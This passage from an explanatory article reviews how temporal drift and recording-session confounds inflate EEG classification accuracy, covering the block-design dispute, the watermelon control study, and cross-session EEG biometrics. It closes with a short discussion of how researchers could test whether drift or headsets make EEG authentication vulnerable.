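Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on five of the six people and tested them on the sixth, which reduced accuracy to chance. This is weaker evidence, since brain signals may differ considerably between people. For the published version, they repeated the blocked recording with one person. When the categories came in a different order the second time, classifiers trained on the first recording did no better than chance on the second. When the order was the same, accuracy on unfiltered data dropped sharply but stayed above chance. This would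 be expected if the voltage drifts in a somewhat similar way in every session and so partly indicates how much time has passed.

### The original authors' reply

Several members of the original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accept that they had used unfiltered data and that drift had inflated the original result, but they deny that drift explains all of it. When they kept only frequencies from 55 to 95 cycles a second, the original network was 21.8% accurate and a newer one 48.8%, both far above the 2.5% expected by chance.

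They argue that activity this fast can't carry a correlation that lasts for a whole block. But a filter that removes slow changes in the voltage still leaves slow changes in the strength of fast activity, which might come from tense muscles or a loosening electrode. In the filtered data of Li and colleagues, the convolutional network still recognised 47.7% of the block numbers.

Their better argument comes from the ten-second pauses. If the networks were classifying recordings by when they were made, they should assign a recording from a pause to the category just before or just after it. They did so in 3.8 to 9.1% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. This suggests that drift played a small part in the filtered data. But brain activity also changes when the screen goes blank, which may have made the pauses look unlike either neighbouring block.

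Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the experiment in random order. Their newer network, trained on everyone's data together, recognised 15.8% of the block numbers, compared with 40.5% of the categories in the original blocks. Li and colleagues had published corresponding figures of 53.3% and 53.4% for their convolutional network. Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Li and colleagues' sessions, which ran for more than 23 minutes without a break. They argue that people stop paying attention during such long sessions and drift dominates the signal. Their own blocked sessions lasted about four minutes.

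They add that combining data from several people makes drift less useful, because each person's signal drifts differently. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not rule it out. With six people and 40 blocks each, a network would have to learn 240 combinations of person and block, and the WiFi network of Cekic and colleagues apparently learned 380 combinations of device and day.

Palazzo and colleagues also could not recognise the true categories in their own random-order recordings, where accuracy was between 2.1% and 3.0%. They think random order suppresses the brain's response. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) tried to overcome this in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* by using 20 times as much data from one person, with 1,000 presentations of each category. Their accuracy was only marginally above chance, though the difference was significant. Some of this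 team had also worked on the criticism of the block design. The brain's response to a picture therefore seems to contain a little information about its category, but far less than the original accuracy of 82.9% suggested.

The sides could settle most of the remaining dispute by showing each category in several short blocks spread over the session and holding out whole blocks for testing. Viewers would still see similar pictures together, which supposedly helps, but the time of recording would no longer reveal the category. The original data can't be used for this test because each person saw each category in only one block.

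### Watermelons and later datasets

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had seen 40 categories of pictures in blocks. A simple network identified the assigned category 88.78% of the time, even though the recordings contained no brain activity. With labels from an emotion experiment, its accuracy was 88.74% when training and test samples came from the same stretches of recording, and fell to chance when they came from different ones.

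A watermelon has no brain, so the drift in these recordings must come from the electrodes, the equipment and the fruit. The experiment shows that a block design can produce accuracy similar to the original network's without any brain activity, but it does not measure how much drift remained in the filtered human data.

Similar problems still turn up in recent work:

- *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which people wrote one letter repeatedly before going on to the next. The classifier mostly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than only letters with similar shapes. If the experimenters recorded the letters in alphabetical order, the classifier may have learned the time of recording.
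- *CoupleFlow* (2026) concerns networks that work out which speaker a listener is paying attention to. Taking training and test samples from the same trial inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. Reusing the same stories in different trials added at most 2.0 points, so recognising the trial mattered much more than recognising the content.
- *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) describes a different error, in which a network can benefit from recognising a picture that it has already encountered in training. Of 19 papers that used one public dataset, 18 appear to have made this mistake. With the confound, networks could even classify pictures into made-up categories.

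### Recognising people by their EEG

Some researchers want to use EEG as a biometric, like a fingerprint or a voice. The task is then to identify a person instead of a radio, and the recording session is again a confound. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* (2020) explains that the contact between electrodes and scalp, the position of the cap and interference from the power supply all change between sessions. It cites an earlier study that identified 40 people with 100% accuracy when it did not test across sessions, but 15 people with only 86.8% accuracy when it did, even though choosing among fewer people should have been easier.

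*Adversarial Deep Learning in EEG Biometrics* (2019) shows that a network can learn to recognize the session along with the person. An ordinary convolutional network was trained to identify ten people, but its features could also be used to predict which of two days a recording was made on, with 75–80% accuracy (chance is 50%). The researchers then used adversarial training to suppress information about the day, as the radio engineers did with the receiver. On a new session, the network identified the correct person from half a second of EEG up to 72% of the time, and adversarial training improved accuracy by up to six percentage points. Suppressing the day too strongly also removed information about the person.

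An accuracy of 72% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so EEG does seem to contain traits that persist between sessions. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* also lists successful identification across sessions with almost every kind of task. Researchers now have much better data for measuring how long such traits last. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) uses 1,699 sessions from 100 people, with some sessions recorded more than two years after the person's first. It enrols each person using only their first session.

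### Could an attacker use the drift?

None of these EEG experiments tested an attack. In the picture experiments, the network was not deciding whom to admit, so there was nothing to attack. An authentication system that relied on the session would cause trouble for legitimate users, because their signals change after enrolment, but it would not necessarily accept an impostor.

An attacker can add silence to a fake just by making it longer. Drift is harder to exploit, because an impostor would have to reproduce the particular voltages and electrode contacts of someone else's enrolment session at many electrodes at once. Wearing a cap only gives the impostor a new drift. If an attacker can feed a stolen recording directly into the system, that recording contains both the drift and the victim's brain signals, so a successful attack would not show that the network relied on the drift.

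Equipment is a more plausible route, because if each user enrolled with their own headset, a network might recognise the headset and accept a thief who wore it. Researchers could test this by having people exchange headsets and measuring how often the system accepts the wearer as the headset's owner. To test the drift, they could add the slow part of a victim's enrolment recording to an impostor's signal, repeat this with the slow part of a stranger's recording, and compare how often the system accepts the impostor as the victim.
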